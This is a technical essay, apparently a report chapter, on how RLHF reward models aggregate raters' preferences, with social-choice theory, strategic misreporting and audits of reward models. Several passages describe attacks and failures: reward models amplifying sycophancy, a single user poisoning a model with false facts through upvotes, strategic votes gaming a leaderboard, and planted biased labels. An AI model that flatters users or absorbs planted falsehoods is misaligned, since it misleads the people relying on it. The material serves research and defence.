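In the examples so far, raters always chose the answer they preferred. Real raters are less consistent, and a group that wavers loses influence. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A but choose it with a probability of only 0.55, while the other 40 per cent prefer B and choose it with a probability of 0.95. A then wins

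0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35,

or 35 per cent of comparisons, and ends up 0.62 behind B.

A group's contribution to the winning margin is its share of the raters multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a member chooses the group's preferred answer. The larger group has 60 per cent of the raters and q = 0.55, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The smaller group has 40 per cent and q = 0.95, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, six times as much. At these levels of consistency, the smaller group could outvote the larger one with any share of the raters above 10 per cent.

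This may be a good thing if people waver because they don't care much. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that person's own scores. The larger group then values A over B by only log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and the smaller group values B over A by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Average utility favours B by 1.06, so the pooled fit correctly ranks B first. If everyone had voted without wavering, it would have ranked A first. Inconsistency can therefore show some of the strength of feeling that the college-aid votes left out.

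But raters may also waver because they are rushed or reading in a second language. In that case, the larger group loses for reasons unrelated to how much it cares. Either way, A gets 35 per cent of the choices.

Labelling by majority vote doesn't restore the larger group's power, because the vote counts raters' choices rather than their underlying preferences. A panel of three random raters would choose A only 28 per cent of the time, and larger panels even less often.

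### How the policy enlarges a small lead

As in the earlier 51–49 example, a weak KL penalty exaggerates a small lead. A 60–40 split gives A a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, the trained policy's odds of producing A over B are e^(0.405/β). At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so A appears 98.3 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, B would practically never appear.

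The next table applies this calculation to the examples above. In each case, 60 per cent of the raters prefer A to B.

| What the reward model trains on | Score gap | How often the policy gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only, consistent raters | A leads by 0.41 | 98.3% |
| A, B and C, consistent raters | B leads by 0.31 | 4.5% |
| A and B only, with the larger group wavering | B leads by 0.62 | 0.2% |

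Adding C to the comparisons cuts the frequency of A from 98.3 to 4.5 per cent, without any rater changing their mind. As before, these figures assume a perfect fit and a fully trained policy.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the language model gives A and B equally often, and A scores higher. If the developer samples six answers, users see A unless all six are B, so they see it 98.4 per cent of the time. That figure is the same whether A is ahead by 0.001 or by 10.

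Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured this kind of amplification. For each question in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As N increased, best-of-N sampling made the language model agree with users' mistakes more often on those questions, and less often on the questions where corrections scored higher.

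The experiment shows that selecting answers by score pushes behaviour further in the direction of the reward model's existing bias. It studied a bias in the reward models rather than a split between groups of raters, so it doesn't test the 98 per cent figure.

*Diverse Preference Learning* proposes a way to weaken the effect, called Soft Preference Learning. The usual KL penalty both keeps the policy close to the reference model and keeps its answers varied, and the new method uses a separate setting for each. With the variety setting at 1, the policy's odds are the ratio of the raters' vote shares multiplied by a factor from the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a 60–40 vote would therefore produce a 60–40 policy.

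In tests with the language model Mistral-7B, the method produced more varied answers with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual approach. It worked best at settings between standard training and full proportionality, and quality fell when the researchers increased variety too much. They suggest this may be because some disagreement in the data is error. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* also aims for a policy that matches raters' preferences, but only on prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion.

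### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda theorem lets every response have its own score, but a real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. It converts each prompt-response pair into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer adds these up with fixed weights to get the score. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features, according to Liu and colleagues.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when the features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. This can happen even if every rater supplies a complete ranking, and the proof also covers a wide family of other loss functions. It cannot happen when each response has its own score, because a response that every rater ranks higher must have a higher Borda score.

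The proof uses six responses with two features each, and the table gives a numerical example of this construction. Three raters score the responses with feature weights of 1 and 4, and two raters use weights of −1 and 0. The reward model receives only the resulting rankings.

| Response | Features | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
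| A2 | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B1 | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B2 | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five raters prefer C2 to C1, but the reward model scores C1 higher. C2 has slightly more of the second feature, which three raters value highly, and slightly less of the first, which the other two dislike. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.22 and the second about 0.09. The first weight is positive because the three raters also like that feature, so having less of it lowers C2's score, even though the other two prefer C2 for that reason. The second weight is too small for C2's extra amount of the second feature to make up the difference.

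The same example shows a second failure that Ge and colleagues proved. The three raters' ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the weights 1 and 4 would reproduce it, but the fit returns a different ranking.

The reversal here is small. With β = 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to give either answer, the policy would give C1 over C2 about 54 per cent of the time. The theorem proves only that such failures can occur, and Ge and colleagues did not measure how often they do. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, and with several thousand features the model can rank a handful of answers to one prompt in almost any order. The difficulty is that it must use the same weights for every prompt. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended this failure result to more flexible reward models, so training only the last layer is not the sole cause.

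Majority labels solve only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues show that if some set of weights can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair, fitting to majority labels will find that ranking. But they also prove that any method limited to weighted sums of features will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. Such a method treats a 5–0 vote the same as a 3–2 vote. Xiao and colleagues' stronger guarantees for majority labels depend on every response having its own score.

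Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses the unanimous votes. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it chooses a ranking whose first response has the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. The rule satisfies both conditions that Bradley-Terry fitting failed, and a computer can apply it by solving a series of small optimisation problems. In the six-response example, it puts C2 back above C1. The full ranking matches that of the three raters, so the other two raters lose on every pair where the groups disagree.

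## One rater who misreports

A rater who understands how reward models pool labels can sometimes gain by lying. In the five-rater example, three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Honest labels put B first, because the fitted scores follow the Borda count. If the three who prefer A falsely rank C above B and leave their labels involving A unchanged, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins. Voting theorists call this tactic burying.

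The lie works without all three raters. As before, the last column assumes a perfect fit, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives every answer the same probability.

| Raters who falsely rank C above B | Borda scores of A, B, C | How often the policy gives A rather than B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 4.5% |
| One | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 50% |
| Two | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 94% |
| Three | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 99.6% |

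Lying can backfire if the other side does it too. Once all three have buried B, the other two raters can no longer make B win, but they prefer C to A. If they rank C above B, C wins with a Borda score of 0.7, even though all five raters prefer B to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for rewarding this kind of misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always choose the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one. Such a rule would choose A here if every rater labeled honestly, and the two dissenters could not change that by lying.

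### How many votes it takes

In *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2019) calculated how often a bloc could overturn a Borda result in a large electorate, assuming that every division of voters among the possible rankings was equally likely. A bloc could succeed in 50 per cent of cases with three alternatives, 96 per cent with four and 99.8 per cent with five. Plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, was also vulnerable, with figures of 29, 87 and 99.5 per cent. These are upper limits because the bloc included everybody who preferred some other alternative to the winner, and nobody outside it responded.

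Smaller blocs can succeed if the contest is close. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) showed that when n people vote independently, the critical size for a bloc is around √n. Among 10,000 voters, a bloc much smaller than 100 can hardly ever change the winner, while one much larger can nearly always choose it. The result assumes that every candidate keeps a real chance of winning however large the electorate grows. If opinion clearly favours one candidate, the bloc needs a fixed share of the votes.

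*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) added simulated strategic votes to more than 100,000 real votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and Bradley-Terry scores rank the models. The added votes were meant to promote one of the 55 models. The simplest strategy voted for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two models. With up to 10,000 added votes, it raised models by as many as 15 places. A slower method, which recalculated the scores to choose each vote, raised them by up to 20. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

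Adding a tenth to the data is a lot for an ordinary user, but WebGPT's five most prolific raters each supplied about a tenth of its data. The experiment ranked models rather than training a reward model, so it shows that strategic votes change Bradley-Terry scores on real data, but not how far they would move a policy.

### One liar among honest raters

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage a single strategic rater can do. Each of k raters receives a fixed set of n comparisons. Rater i values an answer at

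r_i = θ_i · φ(answer),

where φ lists the answer's features and θ_i lists the weight that rater gives to each. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights. A strategic rater chooses as if they had different weights, in order to get a policy that scores better on their true ones. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about caution. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, and answer Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters label honestly, X wins with an average value of 0.5 to Y's 0.375. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, X's apparent average falls to 0.25 while Y's stays at 0.375, so Y wins. The first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

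The paper's worst case uses a feature that no rater cares about, such as exclamation marks. Suppose ten raters each value X at 1 and Y at 0, while an eleventh values X at 0 and Y at 0.01. Y also has many exclamation marks. The eleventh rater pretends to care about them and gives them a weight of 10, the largest the method allows. Y's claimed value then narrowly exceeds the ten raters' combined value for X, so the policy chooses Y and the true total value falls from about 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

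That conclusion holds for the share of the possible reward that the policy loses. The absolute loss is limited because one rater's claims can shift the comparison between two answers by at most 20 points if values run from −10 to 10. The honest raters therefore lose at most 20 points in total, which is 2 per person among ten people but only 0.02 among a thousand. In the example, the policy loses nearly all of the possible reward because the ten have such weak preferences.

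The example also depends on how the method combines raters. The liar manipulates Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each rater's reward function separately and then averages them, so an exaggerated preference counts in full. An ordinary reward model pools the raters' choices instead. If the eleven raters compared X and Y equally often, the ten would choose X 73 per cent of the time, and the most the liar could do is choose Y every time. That would cut X's lead from 0.89 to 0.68, and X would still win.

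### The cost of ruling out lies

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule with at least three possible winners is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theorem to RLHF by treating each possible answer as a candidate. A strategyproof method must follow one rater, the dictator, or consider only two answers. Suppose it follows a dictator whose favourite answer is worthless to everyone else. The other raters share a different favourite, which the dictator likes almost as much as the first. If there are k raters and each values their favourite at 1, the shared favourite averages almost 1 and the dictator's averages 1/k. With 40 raters, the method would achieve about a fortieth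 of the possible reward. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't improve the worst case.

The paper's theorem proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method performs k times worse than the best policy. The abstract states this without the worst-case qualification, but a dictator who shares the other raters' tastes would produce a good policy.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also doesn't establish how often a lie would work. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) considered voters who choose their rankings at random. They defined a voter's manipulation power as the chance that a random false ranking would get that voter a better result. If a rule differs in at least a share ε of cases from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, the voters' manipulation powers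 add up to at least Cε⁶, where C is a very small constant.

Because this is a total over all voters, each voter's power can still shrink as the electorate grows. Under plurality voting with n voters, each voter can manipulate only about 1/√n of the possible elections, or roughly 1 per cent when there are 10,000 voters.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that nearly removes the incentive to lie, under an extra assumption. It has four steps:

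1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, considering every value within the margins.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The median protects against exaggeration. If five raters give caution weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, both the average and the median are 0.5. If the last rater claims a weight of 10, the average rises to 2.32 but the median stays at 0.5.

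The extra assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently, anywhere within its range. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median, so with exact estimates and an odd number of raters, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Real features can rarely be set independently. A more detailed answer, for example, is usually longer. The earlier example also violates the assumption, because Y offers more detail than X only by giving up caution.

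Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(d/n) by lying, ignoring logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons the rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons give less information about the policies that training could produce. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and the 385 comparisons that WebGPT's contractors averaged, √(d/n) is 3.3. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 410,000 comparisons per rater, so the guarantee is of little use for a model of that size.

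They also claim that the policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average. That is true of symmetric distributions but not of lopsided ones, which the theorem allows. In the college-aid example, the average value of the grant information is 1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many students the company asks, so the method would leave the information out, as ordinary RLHF did.

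### What a liar needs to know

To bury B, the raters who prefer A must know that B is the main rival. If they guess wrong, they may help C win. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers at once, so they could see the candidates, but they usually could not see anyone else's rankings. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately set these obstacles aside when they define strategyproofness, which must hold even against a rater who knows everything. A paid contractor may also have little to gain from changing the policy, and could lose the job if the developer checks their labels.

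The number of people who label the same material affects the risk in two ways. A rater who is alone on a prompt, as InstructGPT's usually were, gets their favourite by ranking honestly, so lying helps only if labels on other prompts would pull the scores elsewhere. But when someone does lie about a topic that other raters neglect, no opposing labels counter the lie. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could plant false facts in a language model for all its users, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The user prompted the model until it produced the desired falsehood, then rewarded it. Few other users are likely to vote on an invented fact.

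Lies are easier to catch when several raters label the same comparisons. In the five-rater example, everyone sincerely prefers B to C, so a lone rater who reports the opposite would stand out. But a developer who removed raters for such disagreements would also remove sincere dissenters.

Under some conditions, honesty is the best strategy even with ordinary pooling. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each rater values an answer as a weighted sum of known features and never chooses by mistake. They also assume that the trained model faces the same mix of paired choices as the raters did, and picks each answer with its Bradley-Terry probability. On average, the model then serves each rater exactly as well as a lottery that settles every choice by copying a randomly drawn rater, and no rater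 can gain by lying in such a lottery.

The five-rater example shows why the two conclusions differ. Suppose the three raters who lie value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and the model must choose between each pair equally often. Ranking B last makes the model choose A over B more often, but it also makes it choose C over B more often, and the liars' average reward falls from 1.27 to 1.07. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer never has to choose between B and C, so the lie doesn't reduce their reward. Standard RLHF with a weak KL penalty is closer to this kind of policy.

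### Arrow's theorem and near-dictators

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group preference between every pair of alternatives. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, states it with three conditions, for three or more alternatives:

- **Transitivity:** if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's preference between A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
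- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.

Any rule that always meets all three is a dictatorship. Majority voting on each pair fails transitivity. If three raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Such cycles might be too rare to matter. If three raters choose rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6 per cent) produce a majority cycle. For other rules, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one combination fails, and with 40 random raters a single combination has a probability of 6⁻⁴⁰. A rule could therefore fail so rarely that the theorem seems not to matter in practice.

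Mossel proved that when votes are random and independent, a pairwise rule that is almost always transitive must be close to a dictatorship or to a rule that breaches unanimity. With three or more alternatives, the pairwise rules that are always transitive either follow a dictator's ranking, reverse it, or fix part of the order in advance, for instance by putting A first whatever anyone thinks. If a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but differs from each of these in more than a share ε of cases, its chance of producing a cycle is at least a positive amount that depends on ε and the number of alternatives, but not on the number of voters.

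Mossel's lower bound on the chance of a cycle was exp(−C/ε²¹), which is practically zero for small ε. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) raised it to Cε³ for three alternatives and showed that this bound can't be improved much. Halving ε divides the guaranteed chance of a cycle by eight. Keller's constant C is extremely small, so the formula is useful for seeing how the risk scales with ε, but not for estimating a realistic probability for a given panel.

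A reward model's scores are always transitive, but that doesn't mean it must have a near-dictator, because Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't satisfy independence. Adding C to the comparisons reverses the order of A and B, and so does a lie about B and C. The fitted scores for each pair depend on other answers, which prevents cycles but also makes burying possible. Majority labels do satisfy independence and can form a cycle, but the fit combines them across pairs and so turns a three-way cycle into a tie.

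The quantitative theorems also assume that voters choose their rankings independently and at random, though Mossel extends the result to some uneven distributions in which each ranking is as likely as its reverse. Real raters agree too often to fit this assumption, or the coin-tossing assumption behind the Banzhaf index. If 90 of 100 raters share one ranking, the majority's preferences are always transitive, yet no single rater is decisive.

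## Audits of whose opinions reward models favour

An audit is needed to find out what happened to a group's preferences in a particular model, since theorems about pooling only establish what could happen. Some researchers put survey questions to a trained model and compare its answers with those of demographic groups. This can show that a model's opinions correlate with a group's, but not that anyone from the group supplied a label. Retraining a model on different people's labels shows how the labels affect it. Influence functions estimate the effect of each label without retraining.

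### Putting survey questions to a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, developed the survey method for ordinary language models. They turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the polling organisation Pew Research into a dataset called OpinionQA, which also holds the answers of 60 US demographic groups. For each question, they read off the probability that a language model gave to each option and compared it with the share of a group that chose the option. Their measure, for a question with N options in order, is

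alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over all questions.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale for one set to match the other. If everyone in a group picks "a great deal", the first of four options, a model that always picks the second option has an alignment of 0.67 with the group, and one that always picks the last has an alignment of 0.

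Models trained on human feedback leaned more towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people than models without such training. OpenAI's davinci, which was only pretrained, matched the opinions of liberals and very conservative people almost equally well, at 0.774 and 0.772. The figures for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, were 0.721 and 0.661. The two models differ in other ways too, so the raters may not be responsible for the whole change.

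Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method to seven public reward models, using 493 of the OpinionQA questions. Elle converted the reward models' scores into shares with the softmax function:

share of an answer = e^score ÷ the sum of e^score over all the answers.

The reward models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme politics ranked low. The rankings were fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were most consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less consistent for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

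The level of alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. Elle also compared the models with the people in PRISM, using a different distance measure. Alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for one built on Pythia 7B.

### How a model with no opinions can score well

These alignment scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as their order. Suppose a group splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question. A reward model that scores "yes" 0.41 higher than "no" matches that split and has an alignment of 1. If all its scores were ten times larger, the softmax would give "yes" 98 per cent and the alignment would fall to 0.62, even though a developer who also made the KL penalty β ten times larger would get the same policy. A model that scores "yes" and "no" equally has an alignment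 of 0.90, higher than the scaled-up model, which shares the group's preference for "yes". Some of the variation in alignment between reward models may therefore come from the scale of their scores.

The ranking of groups has a similar weakness. Elle reasons that if the reward models had independent preferences, every group would get about the same average rank. But suppose each model leans 70–30 on every yes-or-no question, in a random direction. Its alignment with an evenly divided group is always 0.8. Its alignment with a group that splits 80–20 is 0.9 when both lean the same way and 0.5 when they don't, for an average of 0.7. Over many questions, every model would align better with the divided group, even though the models share no opinions.

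This could help explain why people with extreme politics ranked low, if they tend to agree with each other more than other groups do. A similar effect may appear in the results of Santurkar and colleagues, where OpenAI's small ada model matched all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal, better than the other eight models did. That would be surprising if ada had picked up coherent political views, but not if it spread its answers fairly evenly. Running the audit on a reward model that gives every answer the same score would show how much of the group ranking comes from this effect.

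A good match is also poor evidence about the policy that a developer would train, since a weak KL penalty can turn a 60–40 preference into near-unanimity, as in the earlier examples. With a KL penalty, the gaps between the scores matter as well as the rankings, contrary to Elle's claim that reward models with the same rankings will produce the same trained language models.

### The pretrained model as an unlisted participant

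Raters who chose between an assistant's answers may never have judged anything resembling a Pew question about gun laws or marriage. On such topics, the reward model's scores depend on how it extends what it learned elsewhere, much of it in pretraining. Pretraining therefore influences which opinions the model favours, and a list of raters does not show that influence.

In an invented example, the pretrained model's lean has the same effect as 20 extra comparisons, 15 of them won by answer A. If ten raters compare A with B and seven prefer B, A still wins 18 of the 30 combined comparisons. If 100 raters compare them and 70 prefer B, B wins 75 of 120. The lean's share of the total falls from 67 to 17 per cent, so the lean matters most where raters supplied little data.

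Elle's results are consistent with this account but can't confirm it, because the seven reward models differ in both their pretrained models and their preference data. Of the three from the OpenAssistant project, the one built on DeBERTa tended to favour stereotyped answers on a test of social stereotypes, while the two built on Pythia models tended to favour the answer that the question could not be settled. Either the pretrained model or differences in training could explain that contrast. To separate the two, a researcher could train several pretrained models on the same comparisons, then train one of them on several different sets of comparisons.

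Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied which principle takes priority when two conflict, such as giving accurate medical information and reducing a patient's anxiety. They found that reward models trained on human comparisons could closely mirror the priorities implied by the raters' choices. Language models trained with RLHF did not reliably adopt those priorities, so raters' influence can weaken after the reward model has learned from them.

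Elle tried telling reward models whose opinions to represent by adding a description of a demographic group to each question, in three ways. Most of the models matched the group better without the description. Santurkar and colleagues had found that such descriptions modestly improved the match in ordinary language models. A reward model trained without information about its raters may not have learned how preferences differ between groups.

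### Retraining on one group's labels

In their study of toxicity ratings, Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. They also tested whether it mattered who supplied the ratings. They trained one set of language models on women's ratings and another on the same number of men's ratings. They did the same with liberals and conservatives, and with White and Black participants. All participants rated answers drawn at random from one pool, so the groups judged the same subjects.

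Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, meaning how well an answer recognises the user's feelings, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each effect appeared only on the quality that participants had rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

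The technical choices had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did.

| Change in training | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers with one another. The researchers tested it on toxicity and emotional awareness together, so the last row comes from a different training task. They made the two-point scale by dropping neutral ratings, which also left less training data.

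Only the ratings differed between the paired models in this experiment, so the ratings caused the models to differ. A survey audit can't support a causal claim like this. Gender or race may not have caused the ratings to differ, though, because the groups may also have differed in age, country or other ways.

The findings are also less certain to hold for new raters than for new language models. The researchers tested significance by pooling seven language models, all trained on the same two sets of ratings, so a low p-value suggests that an eighth model would show the effect, but not that a new sample of women and men would. Members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44. The study had only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Training models on two random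 sets of raters would show how large a gap arises by chance.

Another difficulty is that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. When rating emotional awareness, Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds of giving a higher rating than White participants, and conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals. Yet the models trained on these more generous ratings scored lower. Generous ratings may change a model less during training, or GPT-4o-mini may judge emotional awareness more as White and liberal participants do. Its scores agreed with two human experts 85 per cent of the time on 50 answers, but this doesn't show whether Black or conservative users would judge the models the same way. Members of each group could rate the finished models to test this.

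Replacing every label with another group's is also a much bigger change than most developers would make. If the effect were proportional to the share of labels replaced, replacing a tenth of the men's labels with women's would lower toxicity by only 0.0035. Because direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, the study measured only how the raters affected the policy.

### Tracing a score back to its labels

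Influence functions work in the other direction, starting from something the reward model does and estimating how much each comparison contributed to it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity to explain, such as the gap between two answers or the model's loss on a validation set.
2. For each comparison, calculate the gradient of its loss, which gives the direction and strength of its push on the model's parameters.
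3. Calculate the Hessian, H, which describes how sharply the total loss curves around the fitted parameters. The sharper the curve, the more the rest of the data resists a push.
4. Combine these to find how far a little extra weight on the comparison would move the parameters, and how that movement would change the chosen quantity.

In symbols,

influence = −(gradient of the quantity) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the comparison's loss).

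The earlier example of ten raters, seven of whom choose A over B, has only one parameter, the gap of 0.85. The model gives A a probability of 0.7, so each vote for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.3 and each vote for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. The resistance is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.1. Dividing each strength by the resistance shows that extra weight on a vote for A raises the gap at a rate of 0.143, and extra weight on a vote for B lowers it at a rate of 0.333. Switching one rater from A to B removes a vote for A and adds one for B, so the gap falls by an estimated 0.48. Refitting the model gives the true fall, 0.44.

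Each dissenter's vote has more than twice the influence of a majority vote, but dissenters don't have more power. The seven upward influences add up to 1, as do the three downward ones, so they cancel out, as they must when a model fits its data as well as it can. A rater's effective weight depends on what happens when their labels change, and by that measure all ten raters get the same estimate, 0.48. To estimate a rater's effective weight in a large reward model, an auditor would add up the effects of switching that rater's labels, not the influences of the labels as they stand.

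Min and colleagues planted biased labels in preference data to test whether influence functions could find them. They flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour longer answers. In a second version, they flipped 4.17 per cent to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then trained reward models on the altered data and used influence functions to look for labels that increased the loss on a validation set of concise or less sycophantic answers.

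A planted length label scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen other label 80 per cent of the time, and a planted sycophancy label did so 71 per cent of the time. Other methods that ranked labels by a score managed about 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. These results are good enough for ranking labels to inspect, but not for concluding that a particular label was planted. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the planted length labels would also flag 36 per cent of the others, and only about one in seven flagged labels would be planted.

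Planting the labels gave the researchers a known answer to check against, but real raters are less consistent than a rule applied by computer. In the earlier check on Anthropic's original labels, which used the length test, people judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. As few as 50 validation examples were enough to find the planted labels, but the success rate fell from 80 to 62 per cent when the researchers took the examples from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's data.

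Another experiment simulated two individual raters, an expert called Alice and a less skilled rater called Bob, who gave different weights to an answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers used influence functions to identify which of Bob's 8,218 labels helped or hurt a reward model's predictions of Alice's choices, then adjusted Bob's weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 per cent. The method could also help describe how a real rater's priorities differ from everyone else's. But if Bob and Alice differed in values rather than skill, correcting Bob would mean replacing his opinion with Alice's.

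### Leaving out one rater at a time

A more direct test is to train the reward model on everyone's labels, retrain it without each rater's labels in turn, and compare the scores on a fixed set of answers. For a team the size of InstructGPT's, this would take about 41 training runs, repeated several times to measure how much the scores can differ by chance between runs on identical data. OpenAI's experiment with five groups of InstructGPT raters left out one group at a time, but it tested how well the reward model predicted the missing group's choices, not how much the group's absence changed the scores.

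Leaving a rater out shows the effect of having that person's labels, which is different from the effect of changing them. If one person supplied every comparison about gardening, the scores on gardening after removing them would depend on the pretrained model and what the reward model learned from other subjects, not on the labels of an opposing rater.

Testing whether the winner changes when one rater is removed can also miss power that raters share. If four raters choose A and one chooses B, removing any one rater leaves A ahead. By this test, no rater has any influence, even though the four who chose A decided the result together.

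Elle, Ali and colleagues, and Min and colleagues did not measure any individual rater's weight in a company's deployed reward model. That would require the comparisons, an identifier for the rater behind each one, the pretrained model and the training code, and outsiders seldom have all four.

### Power across every possible panel

Power indices account for shared power by considering every panel the raters could form. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) shows how to calculate them quickly for ensembles, groups of classifiers that vote on a label. A panel scores 1 if its majority picks the correct label, 1/2 if it ties and 0 otherwise. A classifier's Banzhaf value is the average change in score when it joins a panel, taken over all possible panels of the other classifiers.

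With two labels, the answer depends only on how many members vote correctly. If c of the n members are right and w are wrong,

value of a correct member = (C(n, w) + 1) / 2^n,

value of a wrong member = −(C(n, c) − 1) / 2^n.

In the 4–1 example, if A is correct, each of the four has a value of 6/32, or 0.19, and the dissenter has a value of −4/32, or −0.13. Leaving out one member at a time would have given all five a value of zero. The formula also avoids the need to evaluate every possible panel, of which 40 raters could form about 1.1 trillion.

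This version avoids the earlier objection to the Banzhaf index, that real votes don't resemble coin tosses, because Sarpe and colleagues keep the votes members actually cast and vary only who is on the panel. They tested the method on groups of 30 to 150 classifiers and on 22 prompts for an image-recognition model, but not on human raters.

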